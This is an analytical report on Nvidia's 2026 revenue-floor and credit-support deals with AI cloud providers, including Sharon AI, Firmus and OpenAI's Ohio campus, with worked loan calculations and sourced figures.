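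Suppose running costs take $120 million of the invented company's $420 million floor. The remaining $300 million can support loan payments of about $231 million a year, since 300 divided by 231 is 1.3. At 7% interest over six years, those payments would repay a loan of $1.1 billion. (Nishball and colleagues expect early loans to cost somewhere between the 5.9% that CoreWeave paid with Meta's support and the 10% on its unsecured bonds.)

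That loan would cover about 61% of the $1.8 billion equipment cost, less than the usual 70–80%. The company would have to raise more equity or persuade Nvidia to support more of the site. A lender might also count some rent from other customers, but it would then be taking the kind of risk that the floor lets it avoid.

The guaranteed prices are enough to repay the lender but leave almost nothing for the owners. In the SemiAnalysis model, a cloud company that rented its GPUs to Nvidia at those prices would earn a return of zero or slightly less. This helps protect Nvidia, because owners who were guaranteed a good profit would have little reason to find customers.

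### Why a cloud company accepts

A cloud company could satisfy lenders without sharing its revenue by renting the whole site to a hyperscaler for five or six years. But Nishball and colleagues estimate that a GB300 rents for about $4.00 an hour on a six-year fixed-price contract, compared with $6.75 in the first year on a short contract. Short-term rents will probably fall over the six years, but a company that takes that risk can expect to earn more on average.

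Nvidia's guaranteed minimum lets the company take the risk with borrowed money. Kress presented this as the main advantage over "a single long-term offtake guarantee", which would use up the company's entire capacity. With a guaranteed minimum for part of the site, the company can rent to start-ups that want a large cluster for a few months, and to inference providers. Nvidia named Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI as examples of the companies it has in mind. Their customers' needs can change quickly when a product moves from a pilot to full use.

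Companies give up substantial returns for this freedom. In the SemiAnalysis model, a site with short-term customers returns 25.4% a year under Nvidia's program and 40.7% without it. But the higher figure assumes a loan that lenders would refuse to give a new company. If an established neocloud with a good record can borrow against its own customer contracts, it may decide that Nvidia's support costs too much.

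### Why Nvidia offers it

Nvidia says it wants to open up computing to companies that have struggled to get it. It also wants a steadier income than one-time chip sales provide, and a share of rental revenue can continue for years. Kress said the model could bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term. That is modest for a company that had $96 billion of revenue in the quarter to July 2026. At that rate, $4 billion a year would be about 1% of its sales.

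The effect on Nvidia's customer base may matter more. The Information reported that a handful of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google, buy most of Nvidia's chips, and that many of them are developing competing ones. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers*, also writes that one purpose of the program is to reduce Nvidia's dependence on hyperscalers. Neoclouds are less likely to develop competing chips. Kress described customers beyond the hyperscalers as having "no interest in designing their own custom silicon".

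Sales to this wider group, which Nvidia reports as AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise (ACIE), reached $40 billion in the quarter to July, up 138% from a year earlier, compared with $49 billion for hyperscalers. But some of the ACIE growth came from hyperscalers renting from neoclouds, so the figures understate Nvidia's dependence on its largest customers.

Kress expected supply to limit Nvidia's sales until at least January 2028. As long as it does, the program can do little to increase total sales, because other customers would have bought the chips. It can change which customers get them, and it can help neoclouds grow large enough to keep buying when chips are no longer scarce. Nishball and colleagues describe a similar long-term goal. They expect lenders to learn from these deals how to judge a neocloud on its own business, after which Nvidia could withdraw its support.

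### "We're not making loans"

Kress's statement is literally true. Nvidia provides no cash upfront, charges no interest and has no principal to recover. It promises to buy computing rather than to repay the bank, and a buyer under a take-or-pay contract normally owes nothing for capacity the seller fails to make available. If the data centre opens a year late, the lender may have to bear the loss.

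Lenders charge for that risk. CoreWeave paid 0.9 percentage points above Meta's cost of borrowing, which Nishball and colleagues interpret as compensation for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver. They add that the best lenders now examine a neocloud's operations, prices and customers even when Nvidia supports the deal. This partly supports Kress's claim that independent capital "underwrites every deal on its own merits".

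Lenders, however, most fear that the data centre will work but customers won't come. Nvidia takes over much of that risk. Suppose Nvidia had instead guaranteed the invented company's $1.1 billion loan. If the site opened on time and stood empty, Nvidia would pay the bank $231 million a year. Under the revenue floor, Nvidia would pay the cloud company $420 million, and the cloud company would pay the bank $231 million out of that. The bank is equally safe in both cases. Nvidia pays more under the revenue floor, but in return it gets the right to use the GPUs, which a loan guarantor would not have.

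The borrower also gets the main benefit of a guarantee, a lower interest rate. A rate three percentage points lower on $1.1 billion saves $33 million in the first year. Nvidia's fee for this, like the warrants it took for its lease guarantees, has value only if business is good. Whatever the company calls the promise, an estimate of Nvidia's possible losses should count it as a guarantee.

### Control over the customers

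The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 August that Nvidia had also told some cloud companies they could rent the chips only to customers it approved, according to Sophia's summary for Reuters. Nvidia preferred them to divide the capacity among several smaller AI firms instead of renting it to one large customer. The amount of control Nvidia sought annoyed some potential partners.

Nvidia has legitimate reasons for such conditions. It wants to know who the customers are because it has to pay if they disappear. A cloud company that rented everything to one hyperscaler on a long contract would not have needed Nvidia's help, and the hyperscaler would have gained capacity that Nvidia meant for start-ups. But a right to approve customers makes the guarantee less valuable to the cloud company, which might have to turn away a good customer. It also lets the dominant supplier of AI chips influence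 which AI companies get computing capacity.

Some Nvidia employees told current and potential customers they worried that this could attract antitrust scrutiny. The Journal's sources said Nvidia had stepped back from the program the week before the report, had paused some of the deals, and might revise the program or merge it with another one. But on 26 August Kress presented the model to analysts as a source of future revenue.

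An Nvidia spokesperson responded that the model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* treated this as a denial, but the program could still be in place with some deals on hold. No regulator had opened an inquiry by then, according to TNW's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026), and neither Sharon AI nor Firmus had said whether the pause affected its agreement.

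### What Nvidia has not disclosed

By late August Nvidia had $36 billion of commitments under its AI cloud agreements but had not published the terms that would let an outsider estimate their value. Each cloud company negotiates its own, so even a leaked contract would say little about the others. The main gaps are these:

- **The share.** Nvidia has never disclosed a percentage, TNW notes. The 20% and 40% in the examples are assumptions. Nvidia also says that it will receive a share only "if certain criteria are met", and it has not said what they are.
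- **The floor.** Nvidia has not said what portion of a typical site it supports, whether revenue from the rest counts, or whether the contracts measure a shortfall in dollars or in unsold hours.
- **The price.** The guaranteed hourly rates are private. If the invented company's rate were $2.36 instead of $3, its floor would fall from $420 million to $331 million a year. Nor is it clear whether supported customers pay the same for chips as others do. A price 5% higher would bring Nvidia another $90 million on a $1.8 billion order, which would amount to a hidden fee for the guarantee.
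- **The order of payment in a default.** A lender would want Nvidia's floor payments to go straight to it, and would want Nvidia to wait for its revenue share until the cloud company had made its loan payments. Nvidia has not said whether the contracts provide for either.

The last of these could matter most to a lender. If a cloud company goes bankrupt, its lenders will probably want to bring in another operator for the data centre. They have something close to a loan guarantee if Nvidia's commitment passes to the new operator. If the commitment ends with the bankruptcy, they could be left with used chips and an empty building, possibly when rents are too low to repay them.

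## Sharon AI: the first announced agreement

Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud, announced its six-year agreement with Nvidia on 12 June 2026, nearly three weeks before Nvidia made the general offer. The companies planned 72 megawatts of capacity in Australia and up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs. Sharon AI described the terms as a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model", the same phrase Nvidia used in July.

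The company was tiny for a project of this size. Its revenue in 2025 was $1.57 million, according to Capital Brief's *Sharon AI shares surge on USD1.25b GPU cloud deal, Canva customer reveal* (2026). It lost $39.8 million, though $26 million of that came from a change in the estimated value of its convertible notes. These are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, so the company's liability grows when its share price rises. Sharon AI listed on Nasdaq in February 2026 at $30 a share. It installs its equipment in other companies' data centres, mainly NEXTDC's, rather than building its own.

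By May 2026, Sharon AI had signed customer contracts worth more than $2.2 billion, according to MarketBeat's *SharonAI Holdings, Inc. Class A Common Stock Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. The Nvidia agreement was worth more than twice as much as those contracts combined.

### A floor of $4.9 billion

Nvidia guarantees Sharon AI at least $4.9 billion over six years, as chief executive James Manning told analysts in August on Sharon AI's *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). That averages $817 million a year, about 520 times Sharon AI's 2025 revenue. As in the general offer, Nvidia shares only in revenue above the guaranteed amount.

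Spread over 40,000 GPUs running all year, $817 million comes to $2.33 per GPU-hour. This is close to the average floor of $2.36 in Nishball and colleagues' hypothetical example, but their site is the same size, so they may have modelled it on this deal. The low rate suggests that Nvidia's promise covers all or most of the site. If it covered only 40% of the GPUs, as in that example, the guaranteed rate would be $5.83 an hour. Nvidia would be very unlikely to agree to that, because Nishball and colleagues put the market price of a six-year contract at about $4.00.

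Nvidia's risk is correspondingly larger. The equipment would sell for about $1.8 billion, as in the hypothetical example, and earn Nvidia $1.35 billion in gross profit. If no customer rented any of the GPUs for six years, Nvidia would owe $4.9 billion and end up about $3.5 billion worse off, though it could use the 40,000 GPUs during that time. That case is extreme, but Nvidia's promise is worth 2.7 times the price of the equipment, so it is much more than a discount on the chips.

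Current prices are well above the floor. In August 2026, Sharon AI agreed to rent out 2,048 B300s, similar Blackwell GPUs, for $373 million over five years, or about $4.16 per GPU per hour. At that price, a fully rented Nvidia-supported site would bring in about $640 million a year above the floor. Nvidia would receive $128 million of that with a 20% share and $256 million with a 40% share.

Those percentages are again assumptions, because Sharon AI disclosed the floor but not the split. A lender would also want to know whether Nvidia has any claim on the equipment and when either company can end the agreement, but Sharon AI's June announcement, its August results and Manning's remarks on the call cover neither.

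### Who had contracted for 102 megawatts

Sharon AI also said in June that it had 132 megawatts of capacity, "of which 102MW is now contracted to end customers". Without the new site it had only 60 megawatts, so at least 42 of the contracted megawatts must have been at the site it had just announced, where Nvidia was the only customer it named.

The announcement doesn't specify whether Nvidia's own commitment counted, but the August figures leave little doubt that it did. On the call, Manning included the $4.9 billion from Nvidia when he listed the contracts for the 120 megawatts sold by then. He also said he expected to announce customers for the Nvidia-supported capacity later.

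The GPU numbers support the same conclusion. In June, Sharon AI expected to have 55,000 GPUs by mid-2027, which leaves 15,000 outside the new site. Its August contract for 2,048 GPUs raised its contracted total by four megawatts, or about two kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 15,000 GPUs need about 30 megawatts. Adding Nvidia's 72 megawatts gives about 102.

So about 70% of the capacity that Sharon AI described as contracted to end customers was what its chip supplier had promised to pay for if nobody else did. Most readers would have taken "end customers" to mean companies that wanted to use the computing. Sharon AI used the phrase again in July, when it put the contracted total at 116 megawatts. In August it instead described the capacity, accurately, as contracted under "multi-year take-or-pay agreements".

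Some of the 72 megawatts may not have been new to investors either. In May the company already expected more than 100 megawatts by early 2027, so the June total was only about 32 megawatts above that figure.

In its August results, Sharon AI (2026) reported $8.8 billion of "total contract value", which it defines as the estimated spending that customers have committed to. Nvidia's $4.9 billion minimum makes up 56% of this total, but Nvidia will pay less of it as Sharon AI rents more capacity to others. The $4.9 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of the least that Sharon AI will earn from a working site, but it doesn't measure how many customers want to rent there.

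### Shareholders paid first

Later in June, Sharon AI raised $1.6 billion. About $900 million came from selling 6.7 million shares and prefunded warrants for another 6.4 million. The other $700 million came from convertible notes paying 4.75% interest.

The shares and warrants sold for about $69 each. That was about 30% more than the stock's closing price of $52.75 on 8 May, according to Stock Analysis' *SharonAI Holdings Inc. (SHAZ)* (2026), five weeks before the Nvidia announcement. It isn't clear how much of the rise was due to Nvidia. The buyers received roughly 31% of the enlarged company, not counting any shares that noteholders might take later.

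| When | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Shares sold in the Nasdaq listing | $125 million |
| First half of 2026 | Sale of a half share in a Texas data-centre venture | About $74 million |
| April 2026 | Convertible notes | $350 million |
| June 2026 | Shares and prefunded warrants | About $900 million |
| June 2026 | Convertible notes | $700 million |
| By 30 June 2026 | Customer deposits | $144 million |

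Sharon AI (2026) reported in its first-quarter results that the investment firms Oaktree and Two Seas led the February listing. Manning also credited Oaktree with an earlier convertible note. He described the lead buyers in June only as "top-tier institutional funds".

None of this was the kind of borrowing that Nvidia's guarantee is supposed to make possible. In August Manning said that lenders had completed their technical checks and that talks on debt facilities were "very advanced", but Sharon AI had no loan to announce. In the first two months, then, investors who were willing to own shares in a risky company put up the money. (They may have done so partly because they expected Nvidia's promise to bring in lenders.)

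With the running costs and loan terms of the hypothetical example, the floor would be enough to repay a loan of about $2.6 billion, well above the equipment's estimated price of $1.8 billion. Real costs are probably higher, because Nishball and colleagues calculate that a company earning only the floor would make no profit. Even so, a lender should be able to finance the usual 70–80% of the equipment's price without counting on any customer but Nvidia.

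The loan depends on the $4.9 billion. The reverse is also true if Nvidia's condition that AI clouds first obtain further financing applies to Sharon AI and the money the company raised from shareholders doesn't satisfy it.

Customers also provide some of the money. In Manning's example of a typical contract, the customer pays part of the price in the first month, which helps Sharon AI order the hardware. Sharon AI's customer deposits had reached about $0.8 billion by November, according to Sean's (2026) *What Does Sharon AI Do?*, an analysis for the investment site Second Order. But these deposits typically stay in escrow until the customer has tested and accepted the machines, so Sharon AI has to pay for much of the hardware from other funds.

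### The customers, and where their machines are

Sharon AI signed two large contracts in the two months after the Nvidia deal. Neither appears to use the Nvidia-supported site, which Manning placed in Melbourne.

| Signed in 2026 | Customer | Value and term | Machines and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | ESDS Software Solutions | $1.25 billion, five years | About 8,200 B300s in an existing NEXTDC data centre |
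| May | Unnamed global technology company | $950 million, five years | Several data centres in Australia |
| June | Nvidia | At least $4.9 billion, six years | Up to 40,000 GB300s in Melbourne |
| July | Unnamed global AI laboratory | $1.32 billion, five years | New Zealand |
| August | Unnamed global AI platform | $373 million, five years | 2,048 B300s |

The AI laboratory's machines are going to New Zealand, so that contract does not reduce what Nvidia might owe. The August contract is for a different GPU model, and it raised the contracted total from 116 to 120 megawatts. The total would not have risen if the contract used capacity already counted under Nvidia's name.

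These contracts are still good news for Nvidia, because they suggest that Sharon AI can find large customers on its own. They also show why lenders would value Nvidia's promise. ESDS has to provide $140 million in letters of credit or bank guarantees, only 11% of what it has agreed to pay. For the rest, a lender has to trust that ESDS will still be able to pay in year five.

Manning said demand for the Melbourne site far exceeded supply, with enquiries for "hundreds of thousands" of GB300s. Enquiries are weak evidence of demand, since a start-up looking for 5,000 GPUs will probably ask several neoclouds. Still, rents were high in August, so Sharon AI had little reason to hurry. It keeps part of any rent above the floor that it can get by holding out, and Nvidia's guarantee limits its loss if prices fall.

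Sharon AI plans to rent most of the site to AI model builders and inference providers on three- to five-year take-or-pay contracts, and to keep a small part for short rentals. Nvidia, by contrast, presents the program as a way for cloud companies to serve customers who can't commit for long. The longer contracts would reduce Nvidia's risk but not eliminate it, because the floor lasts six years and even a five-year contract would leave the last year uncovered.

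The plan fits Nvidia's reported wish to spread the capacity across several smaller AI firms. Manning talked about splitting the 40,000 GPUs into blocks of around 5,000 and said Sharon AI wanted many customers on the site.

By November, Sharon AI's contracts had risen to about $9.6 billion and 129 megawatts of capacity. Sean reports that Nvidia's program still accounted for $4.88 billion of the total, so Sharon AI was still relying on the agreement three months after the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some deals. The totals don't show how much of the Melbourne site Sharon AI had rented to others, because the company counts that capacity at the floor price.

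### Contracts and revenue

Sharon AI had revenue of $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $9.9 million in the third. Its net loss shrank from $430.4 million to $43.8 million, but most of the larger loss did not come from its operations. Sharon AI's rising share price had added $400.4 million to the value of its convertible notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

BTW Media's *Sharon AI has sold five years of demand before it has started* (2026) noted in August that the company was collecting commitments faster than it was showing evidence of powered sites and accepted machines. That month, the technology company with the $950 million contract accepted its first machines, which also released cash from escrow, according to Sharon AI's *SharonAI Announces Delivery And Customer Acceptance Of An Initial AI Cloud Deployment*. By November, Sean reports, all 12 sites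 with contracted customers had power. Customers still had to test and accept most of the machines before Sharon AI could start billing for them. At the end of September, it had $1.39 billion of construction in progress and only $89 million of technology equipment in service.

Sharon AI expects 30 of its 129 contracted megawatts to be earning money from January 2027. That would raise its annualized revenue from $50 million in September to between $400 million and $450 million. The target is lower and later than the company's May forecast of at least $470 million by the end of 2026. Reaching it depends on customers accepting two large clusters in December and January. One is probably the ESDS cluster, which at $250 million a year is the largest that Sharon AI had planned to start in 2026. Its contract called for delivery by 16 September.

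A delay of a few months would not be unusual for a company installing this much hardware for the first time. But the Melbourne site will have more than twice as many GPUs as all of Sharon AI's earlier contracts combined. In August, Manning expected to install them in the first half of 2027 and to bill for the whole site in the third quarter. Nvidia's promise covers a lack of customers, but probably not a late opening.

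The shares had fallen to $50.81 by the close on 2 October, according to AlphaQuery's *SharonAI Holdings Inc. (SHAZ)* (2026). This was far above the listing price of $30, but slightly below the price in May, before the Nvidia announcement, and about 26% below the price in the June share sale.

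## Firmus: a revenue-sharing partner whose share sale failed

Firmus and Sharon AI were the two early partners that Nvidia named in July. Sharon AI sold shares within weeks of announcing Nvidia's support. Firmus tried to list on the Australian stock exchange in October 2026 at a valuation of about $30 billion, but gave up because too few investors would pay that price.

### From bitcoin mining to Batam

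Firmus began in Sydney in 2019 as a bitcoin miner, according to *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026). It now installs Nvidia systems in data halls it owns or leases, and rents them to AI companies on multi-year take-or-pay contracts. By November 2026 it was running about 46 megawatts, with 42 in a Melbourne data centre that serves Meta and the rest in Singapore. In the year to June 2026, Firmus lost $68.2 million on revenue of $50.8 million.

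That is a much bigger business than Sharon AI's, and Firmus has bigger plans too. It wants to add about 865 megawatts at five more sites in Australia, Malaysia and Indonesia. Its deal with Nvidia covers one of these, a campus on the Indonesian island of Batam, near Singapore. Firmus is developing the campus with DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company. They plan 360 megawatts, five times the size of Sharon AI's Melbourne site, and up to 170,000 GPUs, which Nvidia would deliver between early 2027 and early 2028.

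Tim Rosenfield, Firmus's co-founder and co-chief executive, told Reuters that large companies get cheaper computing because they have excellent credit ratings. He presented the Nvidia partnership, which runs until 2034, as a way to narrow that gap for newer companies, according to 金融界's *英伟达联手Firmus打造东南亚“AI工厂* (2026).

Nvidia was already a shareholder in Firmus. In August it joined the investment firms Coatue and Blackstone and the trading firm Jane Street in buying $2 billion of new shares, at a valuation of about $10.5 billion. Telecompaper's *Firmus doubles valuation en route to USD 2 billion equity raise* describes this as a follow-on investment for Nvidia and Coatue. It isn't clear how much of the $2 billion Nvidia contributed or what percentage of Firmus it owns.

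### What Nvidia promised, and what Firmus still had to raise

The Batam deal follows the July offer. Nvidia gave no amount for its support of Firmus when it announced that offer, but Sharon AI disclosed its floor of $4.9 billion. The same floor per GPU for the whole Firmus campus would come to about $21 billion over six years, and the same floor per megawatt would come to about $25 billion. Either amount would fit within the $36 billion of AI cloud commitments that Nvidia reported in August, but Nvidia may have supported only part of the campus.

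Firmus expected $25 billion to $30 billion of revenue from the campus in its first six years, based on what 金融界 calls existing customers' commitments. That is so close to the scaled-up floor that Nvidia may be one of those customers, as Sharon AI counted Nvidia as a customer when adding up its contracted megawatts. But ordinary customers alone would pay the same total if they rented 70–84% of the GPUs at $4.00 an hour, the market price that Nishball and colleagues give for six-year contracts.

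Firmus's other published totals don't settle the question. According to Sean, the directors' letter in its annual accounts mentions $19.4 billion of future contracts with big technology firms, while its offer document reportedly claimed $72.8 billion.

Nvidia has promised to pay rent on machines that Firmus must first buy. Firmus has committed to $8.3 billion of chips for Batam. By Kress's estimate for Blackwell systems, that would equip about 330 megawatts, probably enough for most of the campus. If lenders put up the usual 70–80%, Firmus would need $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion of equity for these chips alone. It also had to prepay up to $550 million of the bill by December 2026, before the customers who had signed for the chips would start paying. Firmus had planned to buy servers with the money from the listing.

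### Nine days in October

Firmus had been preparing to list for months, and its asking price rose quickly. *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (Dina, 2026) compared the September plan with the much smaller one in April.

| 2026 | What Firmus sought or raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| April | Sought $2 billion | $5.5 billion |
| August | Raised $2 billion privately | About $10.5 billion |
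| September | Sought up to $5 billion from a listing | Above $10.5 billion |
| October | Sought up to $5.5 billion from a listing | About $30 billion |

By 5 October Firmus had set a price of A$11 a share. It planned to reserve about half of the shares for existing shareholders, which would have let Nvidia and Blackstone increase their stakes, according to The Business Times' *Data centre operator Firmus said to plan allocating half of IPO* (2026). That left less than $3 billion worth of shares for new investors to buy. People familiar with the sale said investors had indicated interest in far more shares than Firmus was offering, and the banks made the deadline for orders a day earlier, Thursday 8 October.

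Firmus withdrew the offer on Friday. It blamed volatile markets and said the terms didn't reflect the strength of its business. *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO* (Murdoch and Chen, 2026) reported lukewarm demand for what would have been the second-largest new share sale in Australia's history.

The two accounts of demand are less contradictory than they seem, because an early indication of interest doesn't oblige an investor to buy. Some of the early interest may also have come from existing shareholders, who had the most reason to want the listing to succeed.

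### Why investors stayed out

Most of the objections were about price. Dina reports that John Pearce, chief investment officer of one of Australia's largest pension funds, thought Firmus had a compelling story but said, "It just doesn't have a compelling valuation." The Bull's *Firmus IPO Officially Shelved* (2026) also describes institutions rejecting aggressive pricing and a gap between what private and public investors would pay.

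Joseph Koh, a portfolio manager at Blackwattle Investment Partners who looked at the offer but did not bid, said Firmus wanted "a very big price tag" that assumed "near flawless execution". Firmus had never built an AI data centre, and it leased both of its working sites, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus scraps US$5 billion Australian IPO on poor demand* (2026).

Firmus predicted in its draft prospectus that it would earn $5 billion a year within five years. That made the $30.6 billion price look reasonable, because investors would have paid only about six times those future earnings. But to earn that much, Firmus would have to increase its capacity almost twentyfold, from 46 to 911 megawatts.

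The $5 billion earnings figure may also leave out depreciation, the yearly loss in the equipment's value, as companies with a lot of equipment often quote earnings before subtracting this cost. At Kress's Blackwell estimate, 911 megawatts would hold about $23 billion of Nvidia equipment, which would lose almost $4 billion of value a year if it lasted six years. Subtracting that would leave only a little over $1 billion to cover interest, tax and a return for shareholders.

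The Business Times reported that fund managers saw the failure as a judgment on Firmus, not on AI more broadly. *Firmus Technologies withdraws ASX IPO as investors question AI infrastructure risk* (Cheng, 2026) notes that other companies in the region were still speeding up their AI construction. However, Dina counts Firmus among several neoclouds that were struggling to raise money that month as investors pulled back, and Sharon AI's shares were already trading well below the price in its June sale. Firmus was unusual mainly because it sought nearly three times its August valuation.

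### Demand for computing and demand for shares

On 22 October, two weeks after Firmus withdrew, Huang told CNBC that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts". Huang had an interest in saying so, but rental prices that summer also suggested that computing was scarce.

Huang was talking about customers and Pearce about the price of a share, so both could be right. Meta was already using Firmus's Melbourne site, and in September OpenAI signed a multi-year contract for capacity in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI firm Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre* (2026). But shareholders get only what is left after Firmus pays for chips, buildings, electricity and interest, and gives Nvidia its share of the revenue. Sean expects Firmus to earn its margin only from 2027.

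An investor who pays too much can do badly even if the business succeeds. If Firmus were worth $40 billion in five years and issued no new shares in the meantime, an investor who bought at the August valuation of $10.5 billion would earn about 31% a year, while one who bought at $30.6 billion would earn 5.5%. The lower return is less than the roughly 8% that Firmus was discussing with bond investors in November, and a company has to pay its bondholders before its shareholders.

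The minimum revenue that Nvidia guarantees Firmus leaves almost nothing for shareholders, so they are paying for the revenue above that minimum, and Nvidia takes part of it. The guarantee can therefore make a loan to Firmus much safer without making the shares worth A$11.

### Nvidia considers buying more shares

Later in October Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more in Firmus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus After Investors Balk*. This was about as much as Firmus had to prepay for chips by December. If it used Nvidia's money for that, the deal would closely resemble the first half of the hundred-dollar example, with Nvidia's cash coming back to it as chip sales. (Firmus had other bills to pay, though, and the reports don't tie the investment to any of them.)

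Unlike a pension fund, Nvidia stood to gain from chip sales as well as from the shares. At a 75% gross margin, an $8.3 billion order would bring it about $6.2 billion of gross profit. If the order depended on the investment, and no other buyer was waiting for the chips, Nvidia could lose a few hundred million dollars on the shares and still make far more on the order. Its willingness to invest is therefore weak evidence that the shares were worth the price.

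Nvidia's promise to pay rent may have been enough to attract outside investors to Firmus in August. Coatue, Blackstone and Jane Street invested less than six weeks after the Batam announcement, although Nvidia invested alongside them. The promise was not enough in October, when Firmus tried to sell shares at a much higher price. Firmus could presumably have tried again at a lower price, but it chose to look for private money, and Nvidia considered providing some of the equity itself.

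This could weaken one of Nvidia's protections. Nvidia requires AI clouds to obtain further financing before it owes anything, which should mean that someone else examines each project first. It isn't clear whether an investment by Nvidia would count towards that financing, but if it did, the clouds would need less money from outsiders and could meet the condition more easily.

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after a scandal unconnected with Firmus, and Kress replaced him on an interim basis, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* attributes Nvidia's support for small cloud companies largely to Huang's determination to keep demand for its chips strong. The Nscale and Firmus deals now depended on whether Nvidia would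 keep investing without him. The Firmus talks were unresolved in mid-November, and no outcome appears to have become public by early December.

Sean reports that some Firmus investors had a right to bonus shares if the company had not listed by 30 November. Issuing those shares would reduce the other shareholders' percentage stakes.

### Lenders were more willing

Meanwhile, Firmus was negotiating with banks and bond investors to borrow as much as $4 billion, mainly to buy GB300 chips for Batam. *Nvidia-backed AI company Firmus mulls US$1.5 billion bond offering* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks. They said the package would include a bond of about $1.5 billion yielding around 8%, a bank loan at about 3.25 percentage points above SOFR, and mezzanine debt, which ranks behind senior debt for repayment.

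At least two international rating firms had rated the proposed bond BBB, which is investment grade. A company with $50.8 million of revenue and a larger loss would be very unlikely to get that rating on its own record. The rating firms were probably relying on the companies that had promised to pay for the computing, whether Nvidia, Firmus's customers or both. The bond and the loan would each last 69 months, so Firmus would have to repay them just before a typical six-year Nvidia commitment ran out.

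The yield is about halfway between the 5.9% CoreWeave paid with Meta's support and the 10% on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, as Nishball and colleagues had predicted for early deals of this kind. This suggests the credit support did much of what Nvidia designed it to do for lenders, even after the share sale failed.

But Firmus was now seeking much less than the $7.5 billion it had wanted to borrow in September, which would have covered all but $0.8 billion of the $8.3 billion chip order. With $4 billion of debt, Firmus would have to find another $4.3 billion, more than twice what it raised from shareholders in August. It doesn't need all of this immediately, because deliveries continue into early 2028 and rent from the first machines could help pay for later ones. By November, investors had also become warier of high valuations, and the US government was looking more closely at where advanced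 chips end up, which matters for a large site in South-East Asia.

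## OpenAI's Ohio campus: the $105 billion guarantee

Nvidia's largest guarantee supports OpenAI, the AI laboratory that developed ChatGPT, rather than a cloud company. On 17 August 2026, less than seven weeks after the revenue-sharing offer, Nvidia agreed to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults on its leases at a planned data-centre campus in Ohio. By July, Nvidia had committed a total of $36 billion to its AI cloud partners.

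SB Energy, which develops power plants and data centres, will build, own and operate the PORTS-Pike campus at a former uranium-enrichment plant in Pike County. Nvidia (2026) announced that OpenAI would lease the data centres for 20 years, starting with 4.25 gigawatts. That capacity is more than half of what Kress expected all neoclouds to have installed by the end of 2026. In return for the guarantee, the site will house only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia also has an option to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts.

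SoftBank owns SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, and months earlier SoftBank and OpenAI had invested $1 billion in it, according to Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. Nvidia, OpenAI's chip supplier, is now investing another $1.5 billion and will join OpenAI as a part-owner of SB Energy.

### What happens if OpenAI stops paying

Nvidia owes nothing while OpenAI pays its rent. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia pays roughly the difference between a lease's guaranteed minimum value and whatever a replacement lease or a sale brings in, under a formula in Nvidia's regulatory filing quoted by Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), a newsletter for large investors. That minimum value consists of data-centre, power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*.

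Suppose the guaranteed value of one lease is $10 billion and a new tenant's lease is worth $6 billion. Nvidia would pay the $4 billion difference. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays. That promise would be useful if OpenAI had missed payments because of a temporary cash shortage, but it would be worth much less if OpenAI were bankrupt.

The guarantee covers only defined portions of the lease and power payments. It does not cover the chips, which OpenAI has to finance separately. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia remains committed longest if OpenAI stays a weak borrower.

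### How the exposure grows and shrinks

Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins, so SB Energy and its lenders bear most of the risk of construction delays. Nvidia expects nine phases, with the first in fiscal 2029, which starts at the end of January 2028. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by 25 October 2026, when their combined ceiling was $118 billion. This is only weak evidence that the Ohio guarantee is safe, because none of the Ohio leases had begun.

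Nvidia has not published a year-by-year schedule. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, and Nvidia expects the last of the 4.25 gigawatts in 2030. A rough schedule follows from these dates if the remaining capacity opens in equal halves at the end of 2029 and 2030, the guarantee is proportional to capacity, and each part of the guarantee falls evenly to zero over its 20-year lease.

| End of year | Most that Nvidia could owe, on these assumptions |
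|---|---|
| 2027 | $0 |
| 2028 | $20 billion |
| 2029 | $61 billion |
| 2030 | $101 billion |
| 2035 | $75 billion |
| 2040 | $48 billion |
| 2045 | $22 billion |

The real exposure could fall more slowly at first, like a mortgage balance. Either way, Nvidia would still have a large liability in the mid-2030s, when the first generation of chips will likely be due for replacement.

Nvidia hopes to sell equipment for the same buildings several times. Kress's estimate of $150 billion to $200 billion in sales from the campus covers only one generation of equipment. At the 72–73% gross margin she forecast for fiscal 2028, that generation would earn Nvidia $108 billion to $146 billion in gross profit, more than the $105 billion guarantee. If OpenAI bought one full generation and then failed, Nvidia would probably still make more than it lost. It would do much worse if OpenAI leased the buildings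 but failed before filling them with equipment.

### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In July Nvidia was considering a much larger guarantee of roughly $250 billion. By 14 August the Wall Street Journal put the figure at less than $120 billion, and three days later the companies signed for $105 billion. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) traces these changes through reports by the Journal and CNBC.

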